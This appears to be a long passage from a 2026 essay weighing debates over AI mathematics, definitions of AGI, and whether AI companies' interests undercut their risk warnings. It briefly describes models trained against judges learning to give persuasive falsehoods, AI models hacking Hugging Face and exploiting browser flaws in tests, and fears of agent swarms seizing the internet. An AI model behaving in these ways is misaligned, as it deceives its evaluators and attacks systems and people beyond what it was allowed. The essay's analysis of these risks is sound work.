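Some philosophers deny that the Riemann result is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to share a proof, follow it, and gain insight from it. Nobody had read all of Alpöge's 17 million lines, and an ordinary written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said shortly afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

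That is a real loss for mathematicians, but what people have learned doesn't show whether the machine was guessing. A bank whose security relies on the result would care only that it is true. An earlier case also suggests that people can catch up. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. One of them called its implications "staggering".

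### Tasks that nobody can check quickly

The critics' strongest surviving point is about reliability. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the successes into 372 groups. If each group stands for roughly one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of them. That is remarkable for open problems, but a user who didn't know which 9 percent to trust would have serious difficulty. Aaronson observed in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong.

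The Unique Games paper shows the same contrast. Its central argument passed a formal check, but Moshkovitz found the surrounding text so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it, and many of the citations were irrelevant. The model was much better at producing a valid proof, which a computer can check, than at explaining it clearly or choosing useful citations, which a computer can't check.

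Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones, though they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Their project CRUX asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write papers. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results.

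Reinforcement learning may explain the gap. A training program can test a million proofs or pieces of code overnight, but it can't check that quickly whether a business strategy was wise. If developers use human or AI judges instead, the model may learn to give answers that impress the judges. It would then produce plausible falsehoods again, as it did after the first stage of training, but they would be more persuasive.

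The evidence for a growing gap is still thin. Reviewers also reject many papers written by people, and Kapoor and colleagues describe their results as the first in a series they plan to repeat with better models. The boundary between the two kinds of task can also move. Partly because mathematicians spent years building Mathlib, a computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Engineers might build similar tools for parts of chemistry or tax law, though probably not for deciding which research questions are worth asking.

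Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the same pattern, arguing that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI research (post quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The CRUX results suggest that a whole research project takes more than testable tasks, because someone still has to choose the questions and interpret the answers.

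The gap is less reassuring about some dangers than others. An attacker knows almost at once whether an attempt to break into a server has worked, so hacking is among the tasks where models improve fastest, and OpenAI's models had already hacked Hugging Face in July. Designing a new pathogen is different, because a model can't get feedback on whether a design works until someone makes it in a laboratory. A legislator deciding which risks to deal with first could start by considering how quickly a model can get feedback on each task.

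## What follows from disagreement over the definition of AGI

Some critics think they can dismiss AGI without examining what AI systems can do, because the term itself is too confused. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody agrees on what AGI means.
2. People change the definition when it suits them.
3. Claims about AGI are therefore empty.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman of OpenAI said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), when a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI,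 he replied that the word no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft contract and had become more of a spiritual concept. That description gives no way to check whether a company has achieved AGI.

On a podcast quoted by Windows Central, Sam Altman said of AGI that "we never defined that". He proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, and move on to superintelligence. But OpenAI's charter had defined AGI since 2018 as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and people would almost certainly notice a system like that.

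Sceptics have changed their definitions too. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that when programs learned to play chess or hold a conversation, the field changed its criteria to keep machines distinct from people. Other changes made AGI easier to reach. Many recent definitions leave out physical work, which suits companies that sell language models. In 1970, by contrast, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, described by Scientific American, required a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home.

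Even so, the conclusion follows only if a claim means nothing unless people agree on exactly what its words mean, and by that standard most everyday claims would mean nothing.

### Whether AGI is a bad goal or an impossible one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that make it hard to choose good research goals. One is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Another is what they call "generality debt", in which a team building AGI can put off deciding whom its system is for and which mistakes are tolerable, because the system will supposedly do everything. A team building software to read X-rays has to settle those questions early, including which patients the software is for.

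"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" argues that the field should pursue several specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If the field needs a single goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI, although people are unlikely to mistake it for a technical measurement. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is evidence for the paper's advice, because its developers had a specific goal and an established test. But Google DeepMind was also pursuing AGI when it built AlphaFold, which suggests that a company can do both. Whether AGI is a good goal is a separate question from whether anyone will reach it.

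In a lecture advertised by the Santa Fe Institute, Alison Gopnik argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. She says there are several kinds of intelligence, and being good at one makes it harder to be good at another. Children explore widely, adults use what they know to gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on what they have learned. For example, a child who tries every key on a ring learns more about locks than an adult who uses the right one, but takes longer to open the door.

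Psychologists have some evidence for general intelligence in people, since those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern doesn't fully hold for machines. A language model can be excellent at mathematics but unable to remember yesterday's conversation, which fits Gopnik's view better than the idea of a single scale of intelligence.

If Gopnik is right, some claims about AGI are false, because they assume an all-purpose ability that doesn't exist. But the charter's definition doesn't require one. An AI system could outperform people at most work by combining separate skills. For example, a company could run one model that explores and another that exploits what the first one finds. If such a system took over an office worker's job, its lack of general intelligence would make little difference to that worker.

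### Five definitions compared

The charter defines AGI by economic results. It requires autonomy, so a system that needs constant help wouldn't qualify. But it doesn't specify which jobs count, how to measure them or whether physical work is included. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) identifies one relevant test, GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations.

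"Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the six levels, from no AI at Level 0 to systems that outperform everyone at Level 5. Level 2, "Competent AGI", requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. Level 3 requires the 90th percentile and Level 4 the 99th. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", so by their lowest standard a form of AGI existed in 2023.

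Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, also separates breadth from skill. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". The first large language models were not very good, but they were general in a way that a pocket calculator, though superhuman, is not.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores models on ten broad abilities from a long-established theory of human intelligence, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, and a score of 100 percent means AGI. The paper reports results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

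| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

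GPT-5's total score depends partly on how the abilities are weighted. If mathematics counted double, it would score about 61 percent, and if storing long-term memories counted double, it would score about 52 percent. But it falls short of 100 percent under any weighting that counts memory storage at all.

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on what would count as AGI. The definition's supporters include Gary Marcus, who doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, and Eric Schmidt, who predicted in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years.

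*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, credits this approach with fixing the list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can claim to have reached AGI by picking only the tests a system happened to pass. Its main criticism is that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system can count as AGI if it waits for a person to prompt it. Google DeepMind took a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists human mental abilities that an AGI system should be able to match.

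The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

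The most generous of the five comes from four researchers at the University of California, San Diego. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that human-level AI has already arrived. They assume that people have general intelligence, and set Gopnik's view aside as coherent but too far from most discussion of AI. They think it is unfair to demand that a machine be good at everything, since no person is. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist.

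This comparison between people and machines has a weakness, because an exam result is better evidence of a person's other abilities than of a model's. Human abilities tend to come together, so a student who passes a law exam can probably also remember a client's name next week. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released after the comment, scored below half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that untrained members of the public can solve.

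| Definition | What a system must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with little help | Nobody has said which work counts |
| Levels of AGI | Reach a chosen percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Someone has to choose the level |
| Ten-ability score | Match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | The weights are a matter of judgement |
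| Skill acquisition | Learn any human skill as efficiently as a person | No test covers every skill |
| Nature comment | Show broad competence by the standards we apply to people | Good performance may say less about a machine |

### One model, four verdicts

GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because its developer and outside testers have both published detailed results. OpenAI has since released a stronger version, GPT-6.2, but four of the five definitions already lead to different conclusions about the September model.

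Astra probably isn't AGI by the charter's definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 41.4 percent of the tasks on AutomationBench, a test of office work, and scored 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer. OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score. The definition also requires autonomy, and Astra is less reliable on longer tasks. Huxiu reports that it could work alone for about 12 hours with a 50 percent chance of success, but for only about 70 minutes with an 80 percent chance. A model without a robot also can't do physical work, which is a large part of the economy.

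Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for Astra. GPT-5 received none of the ten points for storing long-term memories, so a successor with the same gap could score at most 90 percent. Astra can keep searchable notes during long programming sessions, but it is debatable whether that counts as remembering. Someone who writes everything in a notebook because she forgets it overnight copes well but still has a poor memory. Astra is therefore probably not AGI by this definition either.

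The result is closer if AGI is defined by skill acquisition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

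Even so, the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are narrow and predictable compared with the real world. Efficiency also depends on whether you count money and training data. The 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800, while a person could attempt all 135 of the benchmark's environments for about $1,700 at the rate ARC Prize paid its human testers, which was about $12.78 per game before bonuses. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first.

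By the standard in the Nature comment, Astra easily qualifies, since weaker models already did.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not |
| Ten-ability score | Probably not |
| Skill acquisition | It passes the best available test in one setup, but that test covers too little to settle the matter |
| Nature comment | Yes |

None of these verdicts changes what Astra can do. In expert tests without its usual safeguards, it used previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-defended web browsers. A browser maker has to fix those flaws whether or not Astra counts as AGI. A company deciding whether to let it update customer records will look at how often it makes mistakes, what those mistakes cost and what OpenAI charges.

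The wider effect on jobs is uncertain, but agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't settle that either. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, and a separate finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than expected. Economists need better data to resolve this apparent conflict. If AI caused the shortfall, it did so before Astra existed. Bauschard (2026) makes the same point about schools in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* He calls Astra only "proto-AGI", but thinks a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition.

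The example also shows why it matters which system a claim is about. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof within days of Brockman's remarks, but AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model produced it, while Astra helped check it. Someone who combines the best results of several models may be describing a system that doesn't exist. For a company that can use all of them, though, the combined abilities are what matter.

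### Why a disputed word can still be useful

Many useful words have disputed borderline cases. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they agree that horses are and rocks aren't. Some people define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output, while the committee that dates American recessions also considers employment, income and other measures. The Great Depression was a recession under both definitions, but in 2001 the committee declared a recession although output had not fallen for two quarters in a row. The choice of definition doesn't change how many people lost their jobs that year.

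AGI has clear cases too. A pocket calculator isn't AGI under any of the five definitions. A machine that could do every job at least as well as the best person, learn new ones as quickly and work without help would satisfy all of them. Existing models are between these extremes, so we should expect people to disagree about whether they count as AGI.

A critic can fairly object that "AGI" is worse than an ordinary vague word. Most people who argue about whether a man is bald agree that it depends on how much hair he has, and disagree only about where to draw the line. People who define AGI disagree about what to measure. "Healthy" is a better comparison, because it covers blood pressure, eyesight, mood and much else. Two doctors who disagree about whether a patient is healthy overall can still agree on her blood pressure and treat it.

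One way to rescue many claims about AGI is to restate them without the word. "AGI will arrive by 2028" could become "by the end of 2028, an AI system will complete 80 percent of the week-long office projects on this list without help". "AGI could be catastrophic" could become "a model could find flaws in power companies' software faster than the companies can fix them". Both new claims have a clear meaning, even if they turn out to be false. If the speaker can't restate a claim this way, the critics have a good reason to ignore it.

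Other claims don't need restating, because they are either true under every reasonable definition or false under every one. Under the approach philosophers call supervaluationism, a claim about a vague term is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the term precise, false if it is false under all of them, and unsettled otherwise. "A pocket calculator is AGI" is false. "Astra is AGI" is unsettled, so Brockman and his opponents are both overconfident if they treat the answer as a plain fact. "The best models of late 2026 are at least as close to AGI as those of 2023" is true, since newer models do more office work, have a broader range of abilities and learn unfamiliar games far better.

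One weakness of this method is that someone has to decide which definitions are acceptable. If a company added a very easy definition and a sceptic added an impossible one, almost every claim would be left unsettled. The old $100 billion profit test, for example, is a poor candidate because a company could pass it by selling advertising. People who want to use the method honestly should choose their definitions before they see the results.

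Huxiu argues that the disagreement is itself evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument. That would be reasonable if AGI had a clear threshold. But if machines acquire human abilities one at a time, and in a different order from people, everyone may never be convinced at once.

### A milestone that might not matter

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan start from the same observation and conclude that AGI is not an important threshold. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone* for AI Snake Oil in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model had revived the debate over whether AGI existed. They accept the usual complaint that nobody agrees on a definition but think it misses the point. If AGI were so momentous, they argue, its arrival should be obvious, as it was with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked.

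Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that technology changes the economy only as fast as people and institutions adapt to it. Even if everyone agreed that a system had reached some threshold, companies would still need to build products around it, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore consider a company's declaration of AGI "not an actionable event" for businesses, policymakers or anyone concerned with safety. We could recognise a system as transformative only in hindsight, from what it had done.

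Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress, as the companies do, so this position doesn't depend on AI being weak. They disagree with the companies about what determines AI's effects. A hospital that could buy a highly accurate diagnostic program tomorrow might still need years to decide who was responsible for its mistakes.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was an exception while it still mentioned AGI, but only because of its wording, rather than any effect of a model becoming more intelligent.

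Hacking is a more serious exception to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow change. An attacker doesn't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new model. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules, so it launched a version that refuses the most advanced hacking tasks and planned to relax the restrictions later. Reaching that level was an actionable milestone for a specific ability, so Kapoor and Narayanan can be right about AGI even though some narrower thresholds require a quick response.

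### When the definition does matter

A contract can depend on how AGI is defined, as OpenAI's with Microsoft did until April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that the companies had announced no definition, criteria or members for the expert panel that would verify a declaration of AGI. Neither company could credibly have told a court that the definition was only a matter of words.

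The definition of AGI and the choice of test also affect headlines. OpenAI's launch announcement featured Astra's 99.9 percent and left out the 62.7 percent. Both numbers are accurate, but the first makes it sound much more as if AGI has arrived. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A reader who saw only the headline score and Brockman's remarks would probably have thought that ARC Prize agreed with OpenAI.

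The critics' case is strongest against dated predictions. Suppose an executive says that AGI will arrive by 2030, and the chance of this is 20 percent under a strict definition and 90 percent under a loose one. If investors assume the strict definition and the executive can later claim success under the loose one, the prediction has a 90 percent chance of looking right, but investors have only a 20 percent chance of getting what they paid for. Altman's "whooshing by" remark has the same fault, because it lets OpenAI claim it kept its promise of AGI only by dropping the definition that made the promise attractive.

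Sceptics can cheat in the same way by raising the standard each time a model meets it. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that models from three companies have scored above 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize is now planning a harder benchmark. This is not cheating, because ARC Prize changed only the test and kept its definition of AGI. It had also warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A sceptic who had promised to accept the result and then demanded a new test would deserve the same scorn as an executive who redefines AGI after missing a deadline.

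Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet that neither can win by changing the definition of AGI. They listed ten very different tasks, including writing a prize-worthy book and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The bet is on whether AI will succeed at eight or more by the end of 2027, which both agreed would be strong evidence of generality. Judges will still have to decide some results, such as whether a book is prize-worthy.

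Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by leaving the term "AGI" out of their laws. The laws now in force in California and the EU rely instead on computing power, revenue or what a model can do. California's SB 53 describes the catastrophes it is meant to prevent in terms of deaths, financial damage and specific conduct, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models available rather than with people. Whether a company calls its model AGI therefore doesn't affect whether either law applies to it.

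The permanent ban on superintelligent AI that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar plan would be harder to write in this way, because it would have to define superintelligence before anyone has built it. If the definition required outperforming people at every task, a developer could comply by leaving its model bad at one of them. Requiring only some tasks would extend the ban to pocket calculators, which already outperform people at arithmetic.

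## Whether a speaker's interests count against the claim

An AI company's technology can be dangerous even if the company profits when people believe it is. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A locksmith who tells you that your back door is easy to force probably wants to sell you a lock, but may still be right about the door.

A speaker's interests matter when people have to take the speaker's word for a claim. People can ignore those interests when they can check the claim themselves, as with a mathematical proof that anyone can verify by running a program. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model, so they have to decide how far to trust a warning from the people who can.

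### How far a warning should move a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief when new evidence arrives. If R means that the danger is real and W means that someone has warned about it, then

P(R | W) = P(W | R) × P(R) ÷ (P(W | R) × P(R) + P(W | not R) × P(not R))

The weight a warning deserves depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you start out 20 percent sure the danger is real. An AI company that gains from warnings would issue one with 90 percent probability if the danger were real and 80 percent if it weren't. For a source with less to gain, the probabilities would be 60 and 20 percent. The table applies these numbers to 1,000 imaginary cases, with a real danger in 200 of them.

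| | Company | Less interested source |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the 200 cases with a real danger | 180 | 120 |
| Warnings in the 800 cases without one | 640 | 160 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 180 of 820, or 22% | 120 of 280, or 43% |

The company's warning raises your belief only from 20 to 22 percent, because the company would probably have given it even if there were no danger. A warning from the other source raises your belief from 20 to 43 percent, even though that source is less likely to notice or mention a real danger.

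The company's warning is weak evidence of danger. It would be evidence of safety only if companies were more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear. Someone could argue that they are, since tobacco companies denied for decades that cigarettes were deadly, and an AI company with a deadly product might keep quiet too. If companies would warn with probability 0.7 about a real danger and 0.9 about an imaginary one, a warning should lower your belief in the danger from 20 percent to about 16 percent. But a critic who takes this view has to explain why a real danger would make companies quieter, not just show that they profit from warnings.

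A second source strengthens the evidence only if it has its own grounds for the claim. With the numbers in the table, two independent sources would raise your belief to 69 percent, but if the second were only repeating the first, your belief should stay at 43 percent. So it matters a great deal whether the people who warn about AI reached their views independently.

### Whether outside experts are as worried

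In October 2026, Alexander gave three reasons for rejecting the idea that AI safety is a corporate plot. He argued that experts without ties to the big companies are "just as concerned" as experts who have such ties, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His main evidence for the first reason is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. It was the fourth in a series led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. More than half put at least a 10 percent chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent of those who answered wanted safety research to get more priority.

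*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous survey, from autumn 2023. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. One version of the extinction question asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause such an outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers.

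Across versions of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance in 2023. Alexander's "over half" may therefore reflect greater worry among researchers by 2024, or the wording that produces higher answers. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives average probabilities of 52 percent for good outcomes and 27 percent for bad ones, including 9 percent for "extremely bad".

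People can be expert at building AI without being good at predicting it, and small changes in wording have produced inconsistent answers from them. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median probability that AI would cause extinction or something similar was 5 percent. When the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10 percent, although a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the numbers are clearly rough. The respondents of 2023 also expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones, and it took three.

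Other researchers object to who answered the survey and what they had to assume. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association of AI researchers, says he read the questions and declined to take part. Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do every human task, and he thought this could make almost any answer sound alarming. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions left out how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, ignored her invitation. She suspects that the people who reply are more junior, or keen to have their views heard.

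Self-selection can have a very large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. But that audience knew the event was about AI risk, whereas AI Impacts' invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", according to its *FAQ*. The group also paid people to take part. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median of 5 percent as everyone else, so people already worried about AI can't have produced that result.

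Response bias can more easily inflate the share of people with higher estimates. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, raised the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others. If so, and if 40 percent of respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, the true share among everyone invited would be about 18 percent. That is much less striking than "over half", but it would still mean that thousands of researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe.

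There is less evidence that academics are "just as concerned" as researchers in industry. AI Impacts says that both groups of respondents had medians of at least 5 percent in 2023. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier developers. The sample was small and far from random, since the team invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations.

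Some of the difference may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey which found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Perhaps learning these ideas would make them worry more, or perhaps the people who learn them are mainly those who already worry.

Concern is too common outside the companies for them to have invented it, and it may be growing. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

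Alexander's best-known outsiders are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 50 percent. He worked at Google for ten years before resigning in 2023 to speak about the danger, so Alexander is wrong to say that neither man had ties to a major AI company. Still, neither needed a frightening product to get attention or funding, and Bengio has said he regrets his life's work. LeCun is equally eminent and isn't worried, so their fame doesn't settle the matter.

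### What company leaders said before they had companies

The record supports Alexander's second reason well. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI. The transcript runs to 62 pages. OpenAI was founded two years later.

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate its development. He and his co-founders announced OpenAI that December, so he called for regulation before he had an AI company that it could protect.

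Amodei's interest in cooperation between developers is also old. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped newcomers to the field could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley remembers Greg Brockman responding, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Amodei's 2026 slowdown proposal resembles a plan from years before Anthropic had a lead to protect. The story also shows that people at the same company can have very different motives.

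Alexander overreaches when he calls the old warnings "the exact same" as the new ones. The old warnings gave no date and were about machines that nobody knew how to build. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet. He has held the general fear since 2013, which shows that he is sincere but does little to support such a specific forecast. The sports and technology writer Sharp (2026) points out in *Some of All Fears* that in 2019 Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI also thought GPT-2, a feeble model by current standards, was too dangerous to release.

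It is also hard to learn anything from a founder's sincerity. People who expect AI to transform or destroy the world are more likely than others to start AI companies, and investors who share that expectation are more likely to fund them. We should therefore expect sincere believers to run these companies whether or not they are right.

### How sincere people can still serve their interests

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks that it "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition and that money can distort good intentions in predictable ways. Legum (2026) made a similar complaint that September in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, saying he saw no real sign that Anthropic was reining in its own work. Anthropic later postponed a training run, which partly answers his complaint.

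A disagreement between two people who take the danger seriously shows how interests might bend a speaker's judgment. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that if governments fail to agree on a global pause, he would want the companies that care most about safety to stay ahead and spend their lead on safety research just before they build superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same plan that people who openly want to dominate have. He argues that both groups think powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they conclude that they should build it faster.

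A founder who reasons this way claims both that AI could be catastrophic and that the founder's company should therefore be among the first to build it. The second claim justifies the founder's salary, shares and fundraising far more directly, so it deserves much more suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts the first claim but rejects the second, arguing that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop.

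Altman's record fits the same pattern. He called for regulation in 2015 and for licences in 2023, but by 2025 he opposed requiring approval before a release. He may have been equally worried throughout, but his company's position had changed, and so had the rules he would accept.

### What a resignation proves

A warning should count for more if the speaker stands to lose money by giving it than if they stand to gain. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. He couldn't have known that OpenAI would later drop the condition.

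Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post that drew 159 million views, quoted in Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In another post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt". According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express more alarm in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe. Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon while still employed at Anthropic, had said much the same in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed as a product.

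Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. The journalist Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, is less impressed because Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and spoke up after years of being well paid. The four months and the years of good pay can both be accurate, since Coxon's three years in the industry included a longer spell at OpenAI. Bode also argues that there is no evidence of software becoming conscious, but the post Newton quotes is about companies racing to build self-improving superintelligence, which could be dangerous without being conscious.

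One resignation is weak evidence, however sincere. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and in a typical year each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting with a dramatic warning even if there is no danger. The chance that at least one does so is over 99 percent. The number of people who speak up, and how much they know, is better evidence than whether anyone does. Alexander counts dozens of such resignations, including Coxon's. And 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July appeal for the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Most of them presumably still own shares in their employers, so they are not disinterested.

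Leaving doesn't remove every conflict either. A former employee may keep shares that rise if the company does well, and so have a reason to protect its reputation. One who founds a safety nonprofit, as Kokotajlo and Christiano both did, comes to depend on donors who are worried about AI, which is a reason to keep warning about it.

### Whether the plot would be foolish

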